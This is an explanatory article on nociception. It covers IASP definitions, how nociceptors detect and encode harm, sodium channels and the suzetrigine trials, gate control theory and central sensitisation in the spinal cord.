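# Nociception: the measurable side of pain in animals and simulated organisms

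## What nociception is and how it is distinguished from pain

Nociception is the process by which a nervous system detects and encodes stimuli that damage or threaten to damage the body. It occurs in humans and many other animals, and normally leads to protective behaviour such as withdrawal, escape or guarding a wound. In humans it usually leads to pain as well. Pain is a feeling, whereas a physiologist can record nociception with an electrode whether or not anybody feels anything. People therefore often call nociception the objective component of pain, but they can mean two different things by this.

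When a cook puts a hand on a hot pan, the metal heats the skin fast enough to burn it. Nerve endings in the skin respond with electrical impulses, which travel up the arm to the spinal cord, where circuits activate the muscles that pull the hand away. The cook also feels a burning pain in the fingers, often only after the hand has begun to move. An onlooker could measure the heat with a thermometer, the impulses with an electrode and the withdrawal with a camera, but would have to infer the pain, mostly from what the cook says and does.

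The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), the main professional body in the field, maintains a standard vocabulary for these events. The first three definitions in the table come from its *Pain Terms* (2011). The definition of pain comes from a later revision, which *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) explains.

| Term | IASP's definition | In the case of the pan |
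|---|---|---|
| Noxious stimulus | "A stimulus that is damaging or threatens damage to normal tissues" | The heat of the metal |
| Nociceptor | A high-threshold receptor of the peripheral somatosensory (body-sensing) nervous system that can convert noxious stimuli into nerve signals and encode them | Heat-sensitive nerve endings in the fingers |
| Nociception | "The neural process of encoding noxious stimuli" | The impulses in the nerve and in the neurons that it drives |
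| Pain | "An unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that accompanies actual or potential tissue damage, or resembles one that does | The burning feeling |

A neuron encodes a stimulus when its firing carries information about that stimulus. Up to a point, for example, a hotter pan makes the neuron fire faster. Withdrawal of the hand and a rise in blood pressure both count as consequences of nociception. IASP adds in a note that "pain sensation is not necessarily implied".

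### From Sherrington's reflexes to Perl's nerve fibres

The word "nociception" comes from the Latin *nocere*, to harm. Charles Sherrington introduced it to physiology and set out the idea in *The Integrative Action of the Nervous System* (1906). He studied reflexes in animals after cutting the spinal cord off from the brain. When he pricked or burned the foot of such an animal, the leg still flexed, and this reflex overrode others that competed for the same muscles.

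The Japanese reference page *侵害受容 nociception* explains why "pain nerves" is the wrong name for the nerves that trigger the protective reflex. Stimuli of different physical kinds set off the reflex, and what they have in common is that they are harmful. Animals that may or may not feel pain show the same reflex, as does a dog with a severed spinal cord, which presumably feels nothing in the limb. The term "nociceptive nerves" instead describes the nerves by what they respond to. The distinction is also useful in practice, because researchers can study the nociceptive nerves of an anaesthetised animal without making it suffer.

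Sherrington had inferred from behaviour that specialised nerves existed. A rival view held that pain could arise from excessive stimulation of the ordinary receptors for touch and temperature, without specialised nerves. Edward Perl and his colleagues settled the question by recording from single nerve fibres in cats. In 1967 Paul Burgess and Perl described myelinated fibres (fibres with an insulating sheath, which conduct quickly) that responded to damaging pressure on the skin and hardly at all to anything gentler. In 1969 Paul Bessou and Perl reported slow, unmyelinated fibres, many of which responded to strong pressure, heat and irritant chemicals alike. These recordings showed that Sherrington's nociceptors existed, and experimenters could now find one, stimulate it and count its impulses.

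IASP's 1994 list of terms defined the noxious stimulus and the nociceptor but not nociception. A 2008 revision defined nociception as "encoding and processing noxious stimuli" and explained that pain is subjective, while nociception is what sensory physiology studies. The revision also clarified that some tissue damage excites no sensory receptor, so a stimulus can be noxious without causing nociception. It added that a touch receptor may fire when something crushes a finger, but counts as a nociceptor only if its signal tracks relevant properties of the stimulus, such as how hot or sharp it is, within the painful range.

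The 2011 list dropped "and processing" from the definition of nociception, which leaves some doubt about where nociception ends. UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain* places the circuitry of nociception mainly in the spinal cord and attributes only pain to the brain. IASP's "nociceptive neuron", however, can be central or peripheral as long as it encodes noxious stimuli, so it can be in the brain.

### How IASP separates the two

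IASP first defined pain in 1979, as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience "associated with actual or potential tissue damage ...". In a note to the definition, IASP stated that activity in nociceptors and their pathways is not pain, "which is always a psychological state". The wording stood for four decades. In 2018 IASP appointed a 14-member task force to review it, whose aims included a definition that would apply to non-human animals as well as people.

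The phrase "described in terms of" in the old definition of pain was the obvious problem, since it seems to require speech. The task force at first preferred "perceived as such damage". The philosopher Murat Aydede objected, and some members came to agree that the new phrase might exclude newborns, people with severe intellectual disabilities and most animals, the groups the change was meant to include. Peter Singer, Adam Shriver and Nicholas Shea, whom the task force also consulted, raised the more basic objection that the old definition conflated what it is to be in pain with how to tell that someone is in pain. The 2020 wording, which replaces "described" with "resembling", covers only what pain is.

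IASP published six notes with the definition. According to one, "Pain and nociception are different phenomena", and pain cannot be inferred solely from activity in sensory neurons. The claim in the 2019 draft was bolder, that the experience "cannot be reduced to" such activity. Whether pain reduces to neural activity is a metaphysical question, whereas the adopted note concerns only what is sufficient evidence of pain. According to another note, inability to communicate does not rule out pain in a human or an animal.

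In animal research, "nociception" also has a second, more cautious use. Marshall Devor explains, in a text on the website of the Polish Association for the Study of Pain, that writers use the word when it is uncertain whether an animal feels pain, to report only that its nervous system has detected a noxious stimulus. Describing nociception in a crab therefore does not imply that the crab feels no pain.

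In *The International Association for the Study of Pain definition of pain*, the neurophysiologist Rolf-Detlef Treede (2018) assigns pain to the first-person perspective, because it arguably exists only in the one who feels it, and nociception to the third-person perspective, because others can observe the nociceptive system responding to the kind of stimulus for which it is specialised. He was replying to Milton Cohen, John Quintner and Simon van Rysewyk, who had proposed to define pain as a "mutually recognizable" experience. Treede argued that if pain required an observer's recognition, it would become a third-person concept, and a person alone on a desert island could not be in pain.

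Treede's contrast between nociception and pain concerns how we have access to each, not where each occurs in the body. He calls pain a result of network activity in the brain, and anyone with a scanner can observe some of that activity. He also puts sensory discrimination under nociception and suffering under pain, which is too simple. A felt burn has a location and an intensity as well as an unpleasantness, and IASP's definition makes pain both sensory and emotional.

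### Part of pain, or cause of pain

Someone who calls nociception the objective component of pain may mean that it is part of pain. If so, a biologist who records nociception in a lobster has already found some of the lobster's pain and only has to look for the rest. Or they may mean that nociception usually causes pain. In that case, nociception can occur without pain, and a biologist who records it has not found any part of the lobster's pain.

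IASP's wording fits the causal reading. In *Defending the IASP Definition of Pain*, Aydede (2017) takes it to mean that pains are distinct from their causes and effects, however good the evidence those causes and effects provide. *Does the IASP definition of pain need updating?* (Aydede, 2019) makes a related point against writers who want the definition to list a "social component" of pain. It observes that weather influences many kinds of pain, yet nobody concludes that pain has a meteorological component. The clinical argument for the causal reading comes from patients in whom nociception or pain occurs without the other.

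Researchers commonly divide the experience of pain into a sensory component (its location, quality and intensity) and an affective component (its unpleasantness). The word "component" can lead readers to confuse the sensory component with nociception. They are different, because the sensory component is felt as part of pain, and an observer has no more access to it than to the unpleasantness. An experimenter can measure the temperature at which a volunteer first reports pain, but even that temperature, according to IASP, "cannot be a measure of pain".

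The part reading may still hold for some nociception in the brain. If a pain is a pattern of brain activity, as many materialist philosophers hold, and some of the neurons in that pattern encode noxious stimuli, then those neurons are nociceptive by IASP's definition, and some nociception is part of the pain. IASP's definition neither asserts nor excludes this. Aydede argues that it is neutral, and rightly so, on whether pains are events in the brain. The argument does not apply to the nerve ending in the finger, whose firing is a cause of the cook's pain on any of these views.

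### Disputes over the definition of pain

The best-known complaint about the 1979 definition of pain came from K.J.S. Anand and Kenneth Craig, who argued in 1996 that it did not apply to anyone incapable of self-report, including animals. Aydede replies that the definition has the form "A or B", so an experience that meets the condition about tissue damage qualifies whether or not anyone describes it. He is right, but so many specialists had misread the definition that replacing it was sensible.

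Aydede also argued that defining pain as an experience "associated with" tissue damage is too broad. A woman once injured by a dentist may find the sight and sound of a drill unbearable. Her experience is sensory, emotional and unpleasant, and she associates it with tissue damage, but it is not pain. Aydede would therefore define pain as an experience that "paradigmatically results from" actual or potential tissue damage, or that feels sufficiently similar to such an experience. The task force's 2019 draft used "typically caused by", which is close to Aydede's wording. The task force went back to "associated with" partly because respondents to a public consultation, which drew 808 replies, thought the draft gave tissue injury too much weight. Read literally, the 2020 definition still counts the woman's experience as pain.

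Cohen, Weisman and Quintner make a more radical criticism in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition* (*Korean Journal of Pain*, 2026). They argue that the IASP definition ties pain to tissue damage but also allows pain without it. (Cohen had served on the 2020 task force.) In their first example, a patient insists that something is damaging his back and the clinician finds no damage, yet both positions are valid under the definition. Their second example is nociplastic pain, IASP's category for pain that arises from altered nociception without clear evidence of tissue damage or of disease in the somatosensory system. They argue that it both is and is not pain, because it fails the definition's condition about damage but meets the one about resemblance.

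Neither case is a contradiction if Aydede's reading of the "or" is correct. An experience that meets either condition is pain, and nociplastic pain meets one. The patient can be in pain even if he is wrong about his back. Treede had already made this point about the older wording, which he thought never required a noxious stimulus. But the definition still does not state how close the resemblance must be, or who decides. Aydede concedes this. He cites the neurologist Howard Fields, some of whose patients with nerve injuries had unpleasant sensations that they declined to call pain, and he accepts that in some cases there may be no fact about whether an experience is pain.

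As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose defining pain as an experience contingent on nociception, and nociception as the activation of a "nociceptive apparatus" in which neurons interact with the immune system. Nociception would then be necessary for pain but not sufficient. One of their arguments relies on IASP's old remark that pain "most often" has a proximate physical cause, which leaves room for exceptions. They also cite their own 2025 review, which found no confident demonstration of pain without nociception. That is a better argument, but the more broadly nociception is defined, the harder it becomes to imagine a pain that would count against the claim. Something can also be necessary for another thing without being part of it, as a mother is for her child, so even a sound argument for necessity would not show that nociception is part of pain.

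### A bacterium and a wounded plant

IASP's definition of nociception has a boundary of its own, in the word "neural". Two organisms without neurons put it to the test.

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims away from certain harmful chemicals. Receptors in its membrane bind the chemical and alter a chain of proteins inside the cell. The bacterium then tumbles and changes direction more often while conditions are getting worse, so it drifts towards safety. When a caterpillar chews a leaf of thale cress, the damaged cells release glutamate, which opens channels in neighbouring cells. A wave of calcium and electrical change then spreads through the plant's veins to other leaves, which begin to produce defensive compounds before the caterpillar reaches them.

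IASP's definition excludes both, because neither organism has a nervous system. The bacterium has no tissue either, so even the term "noxious stimulus" does not strictly apply to it. A purely functional definition would drop the reference to neurons and might count as nociception any internal signal that carries information about actual or threatened damage and brings about a protective response. The plant would meet this definition, and so would the bacterium if the definition were applied loosely. A stricter version that required a signal specific to harm would probably exclude the bacterium, because attractants and repellents act on the same protein chain, which registers whether conditions are improving or deteriorating and has no separate channel for danger. The plant is harder to exclude from a functional definition meant to cover only animals, because its signal starts from broken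 cells.

A functionalist could exclude plants by adding conditions, such as requiring the signal to be fast, finely graded and adjustable to the organism's other needs, but each addition makes the definition more like a description of a nervous system. Alternatively, a functionalist could accept plant nociception and maintain that it implies nothing about feeling. This is consistent, since IASP already maintains the same for animals. The neural definition is more useful for physiology and medicine because it picks out cells that an experimenter can find and a drug can block. It is still a convention adopted by people who study nervous systems, and nobody has shown that only neurons could perform this function. Whether software could ever satisfy a definition of nociception depends largely on whether the definition keeps the word "neural".

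## How nociceptors detect harm and encode it in nerve signals

A nociceptor is a very long cell. Its cell body lies in a dorsal root ganglion, a cluster of sensory neurons beside the spinal cord, and its fibre splits into two branches, one running to the skin or another tissue and the other into the cord. The outer branch ends in bare, finely divided tips, without the capsules that surround many touch receptors. When a cook touches a hot pan, heat reaches these tips, and the same cell carries the signal all the way to the spinal cord.

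### From the hot pan to the spinal cord

At rest, the inside of the nerve ending is negative relative to the outside, by some tens of millivolts. Sodium and calcium ions are positively charged and more plentiful outside, so they flow in when a pore in the membrane opens. The protein TRPV1 forms one such pore, which stays closed at normal skin temperature. According to the review *TRPV1 from the TRP family*, it opens above about 43°C and lets calcium and sodium in. The inside of the ending then becomes less negative, or depolarises. Higher temperatures open more of these pores and depolarise the ending further.

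On its own, this voltage change would fade out within a few millimetres. Voltage-gated sodium channels turn it into a signal that can travel a metre. They open when the membrane depolarises, and the sodium that enters depolarises it further, which opens more channels, so the voltage rises rapidly. Within milliseconds the sodium channels inactivate, potassium channels open and the voltage drops back. This cycle is regular enough that a few equations can reproduce it. The resulting pulse is called a spike, or action potential. Each spike triggers another in the next stretch of fibre until the signal reaches the spinal cord, where the nociceptor releases chemical transmitters onto the next neuron.

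Humans have nine versions of the sodium channel's main protein. Two of them, NaV1.7 and NaV1.8, are especially important in nociceptors, and people born without working NaV1.7 feel no pain. *From ion channel biology to clinical practice* (Bravo, Ajala and colleagues, 2026) attributes the rising part of the spike mainly to NaV1.7, which responds to smaller depolarisations. NaV1.8 needs a larger depolarisation and inactivates more slowly. According to the paper, it shapes the falling part of the spike and keeps the neuron firing repeatedly.

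*Pain hypersensitivity mechanisms at a glance*, an earlier overview, reverses this order, with NaV1.8 and NaV1.9 amplifying the first depolarisation and NaV1.7 then triggering the spike. Experiments with a selective NaV1.8 blocker favour the newer account. The blocker lowered and narrowed the spikes but barely changed their rising phase or the voltage at which they began. But it also made spikes less likely, so NaV1.8 has some part in starting them. Most such recordings come from cell bodies in a dish, and the channels' roles may differ in the fine nerve endings in the skin.

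Researchers cloned TRPV1 in 1997 as the receptor for capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, and mice without it no longer respond to capsaicin. The review *Resolvins* recounts that some laboratories found these mice markedly worse at responding to noxious heat, while others found no difference from normal mice when the heat was brief. At least one other channel must therefore help detect heat.

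### Detectors of pressure, cold and chemicals

Other channels convert other kinds of harm into the same first step, a depolarisation of the ending.

| Stimulus | Main candidate channels | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | TRPV1; also TRPV2 and ANO1 | TRPV1 firmly; the share of the others is uncertain |
| Acid | Acid-sensing ion channels (ASICs), TRPV1 | Firmly |
| Irritants such as mustard oil | TRPA1 | Firmly |
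| ATP, which spills from broken cells | P2X3 | Firmly |
| Cold | TRPM8, TRPA1 | TRPM8 firmly for cooling; TRPA1 disputed for painful cold |
| Damaging pressure | Piezo1, Piezo2 and perhaps others | Disputed |

How nociceptors detect harmful pressure is the least understood. Piezo2 is an obvious candidate because it opens when something stretches or dents the membrane, but gentle touch opens it too. In *Molecular architecture of human dermal sleeping nociceptors*, Körner, Howard and colleagues (2026) found the Piezo2 gene active in all the pig sensory neurons that respond to light touch, and also in a type that probably responds only to strong pressure. Piezo2 alone therefore cannot explain why some neurons respond to a stroke and others only to a pinch. TRPA1 and P2X3 contribute to the exaggerated responses to pressure that follow injury, but that is weaker evidence that either channel detects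 pressure in healthy skin.

Many nociceptors are polymodal, meaning they carry several of these detectors and respond to heat, pressure and chemicals. Burning and pinching produce spikes that look the same in a polymodal fibre, so distinguishing them in the spinal cord requires activity from other fibres.

### Fast and slow fibres

Two classes of fibre carry most nociceptive signals. A-delta fibres are thinly myelinated and conduct at roughly 5 to 30 metres per second, while C fibres are unmyelinated and conduct at roughly 0.5 to 2. Myelin speeds up conduction because the fibre has to regenerate the spike only at gaps in the sheath.

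Over 1 metre, a little more than the distance from the cook's fingertip to the spinal cord, a signal takes about 67 milliseconds in an A-delta fibre at 15 metres per second and 1 second in a C fibre at 1 metre per second. People who burn a finger or stub a toe often notice the gap between a sharp, well-located pain that comes almost at once (first pain, usually from A-delta fibres) and a duller, burning or aching pain that follows (second pain, usually from C fibres).

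Experimenters use the delay to separate the two fibre classes in people. Plaghki, Decruynaere and colleagues (2010), in *The Fine Tuning of Pain Thresholds*, warmed volunteers' skin with a laser and measured its temperature with an infrared camera. The volunteers switched off the beam when they felt pain, and the team worked out a threshold and a delay for each class. In *Thermal Detection Thresholds of Aδ- and C-Fibre Afferents*, slow reactions to very short laser pulses began at lower temperatures than fast reactions, so a pulse of the right temperature could activate C fibres alone. However, these C fibres were probably mostly warmth receptors rather than nociceptors, and other C fibres respond to gentle stroking.

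Human skin has "ultrafast" nociceptors that conduct about as quickly as touch fibres, so speed does not identify a nociceptor. Researchers thought these fibres detected only pressure until gene activity in neurons from deceased donors suggested that some of them have TRPM8, a channel that responds to cold. Recordings from living volunteers, described in *Emergent technologies in clinical neurophysiology to study the neuromuscular system*, then showed that those fibres also respond to cooling.

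Common molecular labels are little better than conduction speed for identifying nociceptors. In *Fast-conducting mechanonociceptors uniquely engage reflexive and affective pain circuitry*, experimenters used 5-millisecond flashes of light to activate one genetically labelled type of mouse sensory neuron at a time. Only three types met their strict definition of a nociceptor, which was based on the work of Sherrington and Perl: two A-delta types that respond to strong pressure and one C type that responds to heat. NaV1.8, which many laboratories use to label nociceptors, poorly predicted which types met the definition. The experimenters did not conclude that only these three types can cause pain, and a brief flash may not suit every type of neuron.

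### The stimulus-response curve

Since a fibre's spikes are all much the same size, a single spike carries little information about how hot the pan is. The number of spikes per second carries much more. To see how a nociceptor encodes heat, a physiologist warms the skin in steps, counts the spikes at each step and plots one against the other. The curve has three features: a threshold, below which the fibre is silent or nearly so; a slope, the number of extra spikes per second that each further degree adds; and a maximum, beyond which more heat adds nothing. In its simplest form,

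firing rate = slope × (temperature − threshold),

with a rate of zero below the threshold and a ceiling at the maximum. Real curves bend, and real fibres also fire less as a steady stimulus goes on.

*Periaqueductal grey cyclooxygenase-dependent facilitation of C-nociceptive drive and encoding* reports recordings from 27 neurons in the dorsal horn of rats, the part of the spinal cord where nociceptors make their first connections, during heating of the hind paws. When the heating activated A-fibre nociceptors, the spinal neurons began to fire at 44.8°C on average and fired at about 40 spikes per second above that threshold. When it activated C-fibre nociceptors, they began to fire at 42.6°C on average and fired at about 22 spikes per second above the threshold.

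These rates are for the receiving neurons, and a single nociceptor's rate could be quite different. Each receiving neuron adds up input from many nociceptors, also responds to harmless stimuli, and fires about 3 spikes per second without any stimulus. The neurons also varied widely around the averages. With C-fibre input, thresholds ranged from 36.9 to 52.5°C and firing rates from about 4 to 38 spikes per second. Such variation is useful because neurons with low thresholds can signal the onset of danger while others continue to distinguish between more and less severe burns.

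Researchers can measure how a single nociceptor responds to different amounts of pressure. In *Selective Inflammatory Pain Insensitivity in the African Naked Mole-Rat*, experimenters kept a piece of skin alive with its nerve attached and pressed a probe into it by 12 to 384 micrometres while recording from one fibre at a time. The average response curves closely resembled those of mice, and 17 of the 30 C fibres also responded to heat. Yet the naked mole-rat is insensitive to some kinds of inflammatory pain, so normal encoding of pressure and heat evidently does not guarantee the changes that usually follow an injury.

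### How injury shifts the curve

Injured skin becomes tender, so a warm shower hurts on sunburn even though the water is no hotter than usual. This is partly due to peripheral sensitisation, in which chemicals in the damaged tissue make the nociceptors themselves respond more strongly.

Some of these chemicals open channels directly. Damaged and inflamed tissue becomes acidic, and the acid acts on ASICs and TRPV1. ATP from broken cells opens P2X3. Bradykinin and prostaglandins, which enzymes in the tissue produce, act indirectly. They bind to receptors on the nerve ending and switch on enzymes inside it. These enzymes attach phosphate groups to TRPV1, which then opens at lower temperatures. Prostaglandins also make NaV1.8 easier to open, so the same depolarisation produces more spikes. Ibuprofen relieves the tenderness of a sprain or a burn largely because it blocks the production of prostaglandins.

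In an invented example, inflammation lowers a fibre's threshold from 43°C to 39°C but leaves the curve's slope at 4 spikes per second per degree and its maximum at 20 spikes per second.

| Skin temperature | Healthy skin (spikes per second) | Inflamed skin (spikes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 37°C | 0 | 0 |
| 40°C | 0 | 4 |
| 43°C | 0 | 16 |
| 46°C | 12 | 20 |
| 49°C | 20 | 20 |

The whole curve has moved to the left. The fibre now responds to harmless warmth at 40°C, which corresponds to allodynia (pain from a normally painless stimulus). It also responds more strongly at 46°C, which was already noxious, and this corresponds to hyperalgesia (increased pain from a painful stimulus). In real fibres, the slope and maximum may also rise. Some fibres start to fire with no stimulus, and if inflammation lowers the threshold below normal skin temperature, body heat keeps them firing.

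One group of nociceptors can become more sensitive without changing an animal's behaviour. *Cutaneous C-polymodal fibers lacking TRPV1 are sensitized to heat following inflammation* covers recordings from 270 mouse nociceptors, 142 from healthy animals and 128 from animals given an injection that inflames the skin. Polymodal C fibres without TRPV1 responded more to heat after inflammation, but they did not produce heat hyperalgesia (an exaggerated response to painful heat) when a separate group, the TRPV1-containing C-heat fibres, was absent.

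### Sleeping nociceptors in human skin

Some C fibres in human skin do not respond even to strong pressure until inflammation sensitises them. Physiologists call them silent or sleeping nociceptors, though they respond to chemicals such as capsaicin. These fibres often fire continuously in people with neuropathic pain, which comes from damage to the sensory nervous system. That makes them an attractive target for drugs, but until recently nobody knew which genes distinguished them. Mice were of little use in finding those genes because their skin, unlike that of pigs, lacks equivalent fibres.

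Körner and colleagues recorded from individual pig neurons and measured which genes were active in the same cells. They sorted the 226 neurons with usable data into 16 types. One type matched the known electrical behavior of human sleeping nociceptors: its spikes became increasingly delayed with repeated stimulation, it responded more readily to slow waves of current than to abrupt pulses, and it could not fire in response to every pulse at 50 pulses per second. Two genes marked this type: *SST*, which encodes the signalling molecule somatostatin, and *OSMR*, which encodes the receptor for oncostatin M, an inflammatory protein. The gene for NaV1.9 was also more active in this type than in any other.

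The team then tested *OSMR* in people by injecting oncostatin M into the skin of seven volunteers, with protein-free injections for comparison. They recorded from 60 C fibres using fine needles in a leg nerve. The protein altered conduction in the sleeping nociceptors but not in ordinary polymodal ones. The volunteers reported no relevant change in pain or itch.

*OSMR* alone is not a sufficient label, however. In *Expansion of OSMR expression and signaling in the human dorsal root ganglion*, Mwirigi, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2025) found it broadly across human nociceptors, whereas in mice only itch neurons have it. Körner and colleagues' catalogue also includes a second type of C fibre with *OSMR*, and they recorded only two cells of that type in the 50-pulse test. *OSMR* combined with *SST* and a low level of Piezo2 is a more convincing label.

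Human sensory neurons also differ between donors with and without a history of pain. *Human sensory neurons exhibit cell type specific pain associated differences* sorted donors' neurons into three electrical types and found that excitability and the activity of the genes for NaV1.7 and NaV1.8 differed between the two groups, but only in particular types of cell. This fits the idea that sensitisation lasts in some people with pain, although a comparison between donors cannot show whether the changes in the neurons caused the pain or resulted from it.

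### Suzetrigine, a test of NaV1.8 in patients

If NaV1.8 keeps human nociceptors firing, a drug that blocks only this channel should reduce pain. Bravo and colleagues report that suzetrigine, from Vertex Pharmaceuticals, blocks human NaV1.8 more than 31,000 times as strongly as it blocks any other sodium channel. The drug binds to the closed channel and reduces the rate at which human sensory neurons fire in a dish.

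The main test was a pair of trials that Bertoch, D'Aunno and colleagues (2025) describe in *Suzetrigine, a Non-Opioid NaV1.8 Inhibitor for Treatment of Moderate-to-Severe Acute Pain*. One enrolled 1,118 people after abdominoplasty (a tummy tuck) and the other 1,073 after bunionectomy (surgery on the base of the big toe). All had moderate to severe pain (at least 4 on a scale from 0 to 10). The investigators randomly assigned them to suzetrigine, a placebo, or the opioid hydrocodone combined with acetaminophen (paracetamol), and neither patients nor staff knew who received which. Patients rated their pain over 48 hours.

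The main outcome, SPID48, adds up how far each patient's pain fell below its starting level, weighted by time. Someone whose pain stays one point below the starting level for 48 hours scores 48. Patients given suzetrigine scored on average 48.4 higher than those given placebo after abdominoplasty (95% confidence interval 33.6 to 63.1) and 29.3 higher after bunionectomy (14.0 to 44.6). Over the 48 hours, these differences average about 1.0 and 0.6 points on the 10-point pain scale.

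Bertoch and colleagues conclude that suzetrigine reduced pain about as much as the opioid combination. That is fair for abdominoplasty, where the difference was small and not significant, but too generous for bunionectomy. BioSpace's *Vertex Unveils Full Phase III Data for Non-Opioid Pain Candidate* reports that suzetrigine scored 20.2 SPID48 points lower than the combination after bunionectomy, a statistically significant difference.

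The results support the mechanism, because the drug is so selective that its benefit over placebo very probably comes from blocking NaV1.8. The block probably takes place in the peripheral nerves, since Bravo and colleagues report that there is hardly any NaV1.8 in the central nervous system. *Chasing the Wrong Door for 30 Years* instead gives the reason that little of the drug reaches the brain, but Bravo and colleagues, citing the package insert, report that it does reach the central nervous system.

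A modest benefit also roughly fits the channels' different roles, because NaV1.7 can still start spikes when NaV1.8 is blocked. Suzetrigine also binds more than 100 times less tightly once NaV1.8 has opened, so it may work least well in the neurons that are firing most.

But the trials are a poor measure of how much of human pain depends on NaV1.8. The American Society of Regional Anesthesia and Pain Medicine's *Suzetrigine as a Non-Opioid Analgesic* (2025) notes that the bunionectomy patients had a continuous nerve block until the day after surgery, received fentanyl and other drugs around the operation, and could take ibuprofen on request. Randomisation should have spread these treatments evenly, but they may still have narrowed the differences between the groups. Vertex also funded the published trials.

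The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved suzetrigine, which Vertex sells as Journavx, on 30 January 2025 for moderate to severe acute pain in adults (Pharmacy Times, 2026). Its value in chronic pain is unproven. In a 12-week trial of 192 people with painful diabetic nerve damage, pain fell by 2.11 to 2.26 points on the three doses of suzetrigine (Fierce Biotech, *Vertex passes neuropathic pain test*). The comparison group took pregabalin, an established drug, and no group took a placebo, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to suzetrigine. The FDA saw no path to approval for neuropathic pain in general (pharmaphorum, *Vertex is smarting from a pain portfolio setback*). Vertex planned to complete two larger trials in diabetic nerve pain by the end of 2026.

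Vertex announced that VX-993, its second selective NaV1.8 blocker, did not significantly beat placebo on the main outcome of a smaller, phase 2 trial after bunionectomy. Suzetrigine had also shown its weaker effect after this operation.

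## How the spinal cord and brain process nociceptive signals

Nociceptors end in the dorsal horn, the rear part of the spinal cord's grey matter, where neurons lie in layers. A-delta and C fibres end mostly near its surface, and most touch fibres end deeper. Nociceptors release glutamate, the nervous system's main excitatory transmitter, onto neurons in the dorsal horn. When a cook touches a hot pan, the signal can then make the arm muscles pull the hand away. It can also travel on to the brain, and it can change spinal circuits so that later signals produce larger or smaller responses.

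### The withdrawal reflex

The shortest route runs through interneurons, which connect other neurons within the cord. They carry the signal to motor neurons at the front of the cord, whose fibres run out to the muscles that bend the arm. Other interneurons inhibit the motor neurons of the opposing muscles, which would otherwise hold the arm straight. When a standing animal burns a foot, interneurons that cross the cord also stiffen the opposite leg so that it can bear more weight.

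The withdrawal reflex does not require the brain. The A-delta signal takes 67 milliseconds to reach the cord. Motor fibres conduct at around 50 metres per second, so the return signal reaches the arm muscles in under 20 milliseconds. The hand can therefore start to move about a tenth of a second after the first impulse, while the C-fibre signals are still travelling up the arm. The brain can still modify the reflex, so a cook carrying a hot dish can often hold on to it until there is somewhere to put it down.

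### Melzack and Wall's gate

In 1965 the psychologist Ronald Melzack and the physiologist Patrick Wall proposed that touch can weaken a nociceptive signal in the dorsal horn before it reaches the brain. Their gate control theory would explain why rubbing a bumped knee helps.

In the gate control model, an output neuron sends signals towards the brain. It is excited by both small fibres (A-delta and C), which carry nociceptive signals, and large fibres (A-beta), which carry touch signals. Interneurons in the substantia gelatinosa, a layer near the surface of the dorsal horn, inhibit transmission from both kinds of fibre to the output neuron. Large fibres excite these interneurons, which reduces transmission and is called closing the gate, while small fibres open the gate by inhibiting them.

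Let S be the activity of the small fibres, L that of the large fibres and I that of the inhibitory interneurons, all in spikes per second. With invented weights, the circuit becomes

output = (1 × S) + (0.5 × L) − (1 × I)

I = L − (0.5 × S)

where a negative result counts as zero. Melzack and Wall placed the inhibition on the endings of the incoming fibres, so subtracting it at the output neuron is a simplification.

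| Large-fibre activity (L) | Output after a mild injury (S = 20) | Output after a severe injury (S = 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no rubbing) | 20 | 40 |
| 10 (light contact) | 25 | 45 |
| 20 (gentle rubbing) | 20 | 50 |
| 40 (firm rubbing) | 10 | 40 |

Firmly rubbing the mild injury gives I = 40 − 10 = 30, so the output is 20 + 20 − 30 = 10, half of what it was without rubbing. Once the interneurons are active, each extra touch spike adds 0.5 to the output directly and subtracts 1 through inhibition. Light contact slightly increases the output because it excites the output neuron without activating the interneurons. After the severe injury, the small fibres suppress the interneurons so strongly that even firm rubbing doesn't reduce the output.

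Later evidence contradicted the idea that small fibres inhibit the interneurons. Nociceptors release glutamate, which is excitatory, so they cannot inhibit the interneurons directly. Noxious stimuli also excite many of the inhibitory neurons in the dorsal horn. Rubbing still reduces the output after removing this inhibition from the model. I then equals L, and firm rubbing lowers the output from 20 to 0 after the mild injury and from 40 to 20 after the severe one.

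The theory also made pain depend on the balance between large and small fibres, with no essential role for fibres specialised for harm. A few years later, Perl recorded from such fibres, so there was no longer a reason to leave them out. The substantia gelatinosa, which the theory treated as a uniform set of inhibitory cells, contains many types of neuron, most of them excitatory. *Pain modulation in the spinal cord*, a reassessment published almost six decades after the theory, describes the original circuit as over-simple and based on very limited data, and adds that Wall himself had recognised this over-simplification by 1996.

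The central idea of the gate theory survived. *The Gate Theory of Pain Revisited*, which turns the circuit into a computer model, quotes Wall's view that the existence of a gate "is no longer open to doubt", although he still considered its function and detailed mechanism uncertain. Clinicians still use a treatment based on the theory, transcutaneous electrical nerve stimulation (TENS), which activates large fibres through electrodes on the skin.

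### Wind-up and central sensitisation

The gate affects a signal as it arrives, but dorsal horn neurons can also change with use, so that the same input later produces a larger output. *The Path to Discovery of Windup and Central Sensitization* (Mendell, 2022) traces the first example to the mid-1960s, when successive volleys of impulses in C fibres produced longer and longer bursts in spinal neurons. This became known as wind-up.

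Wind-up depends largely on the NMDA receptor, a channel that glutamate opens. At rest, a magnesium ion blocks the channel, so glutamate alone has little effect on it. *Neuroanatomy of spinal nociception and pain in dogs and cats* describes how other glutamate receptors, together with the transmitter substance P, depolarise the neuron and drive the magnesium out. Calcium then enters and makes the neuron more excitable. If the next volley arrives before the depolarisation has faded, its effect adds to what remains.

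The withdrawal reflex also shows wind-up. *Windup of Nociceptive Flexion Reflex Depends on Synaptic and Intrinsic Properties* reports that in rats the same receptors and channels control wind-up of the reflex and of dorsal horn neurons. The amplification therefore seems to happen mostly in the dorsal horn, before the signal reaches the motor neurons.

Wind-up fades soon after the volleys stop, whereas central sensitisation can last for hours or longer. In 1983 Clifford Woolf reported that injuring a rat's foot made the withdrawal reflex stronger and easier to trigger, and that part of this change arose in the spinal cord. Until then most researchers had attributed tenderness after an injury to the nociceptors in the injured skin.

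Central sensitisation also strengthens responses to inputs that did not cause it. Peripheral sensitisation can explain why a burn is tender, but the healthy skin around it often becomes tender too. Central sensitisation lowers the threshold of dorsal horn neurons, so weak inputs from neighbouring skin, including touch, can make them fire. A neuron that used to respond mainly to burns and pinches may then respond strongly to the brush of a sleeve, which makes its firing a less reliable sign of a noxious stimulus.

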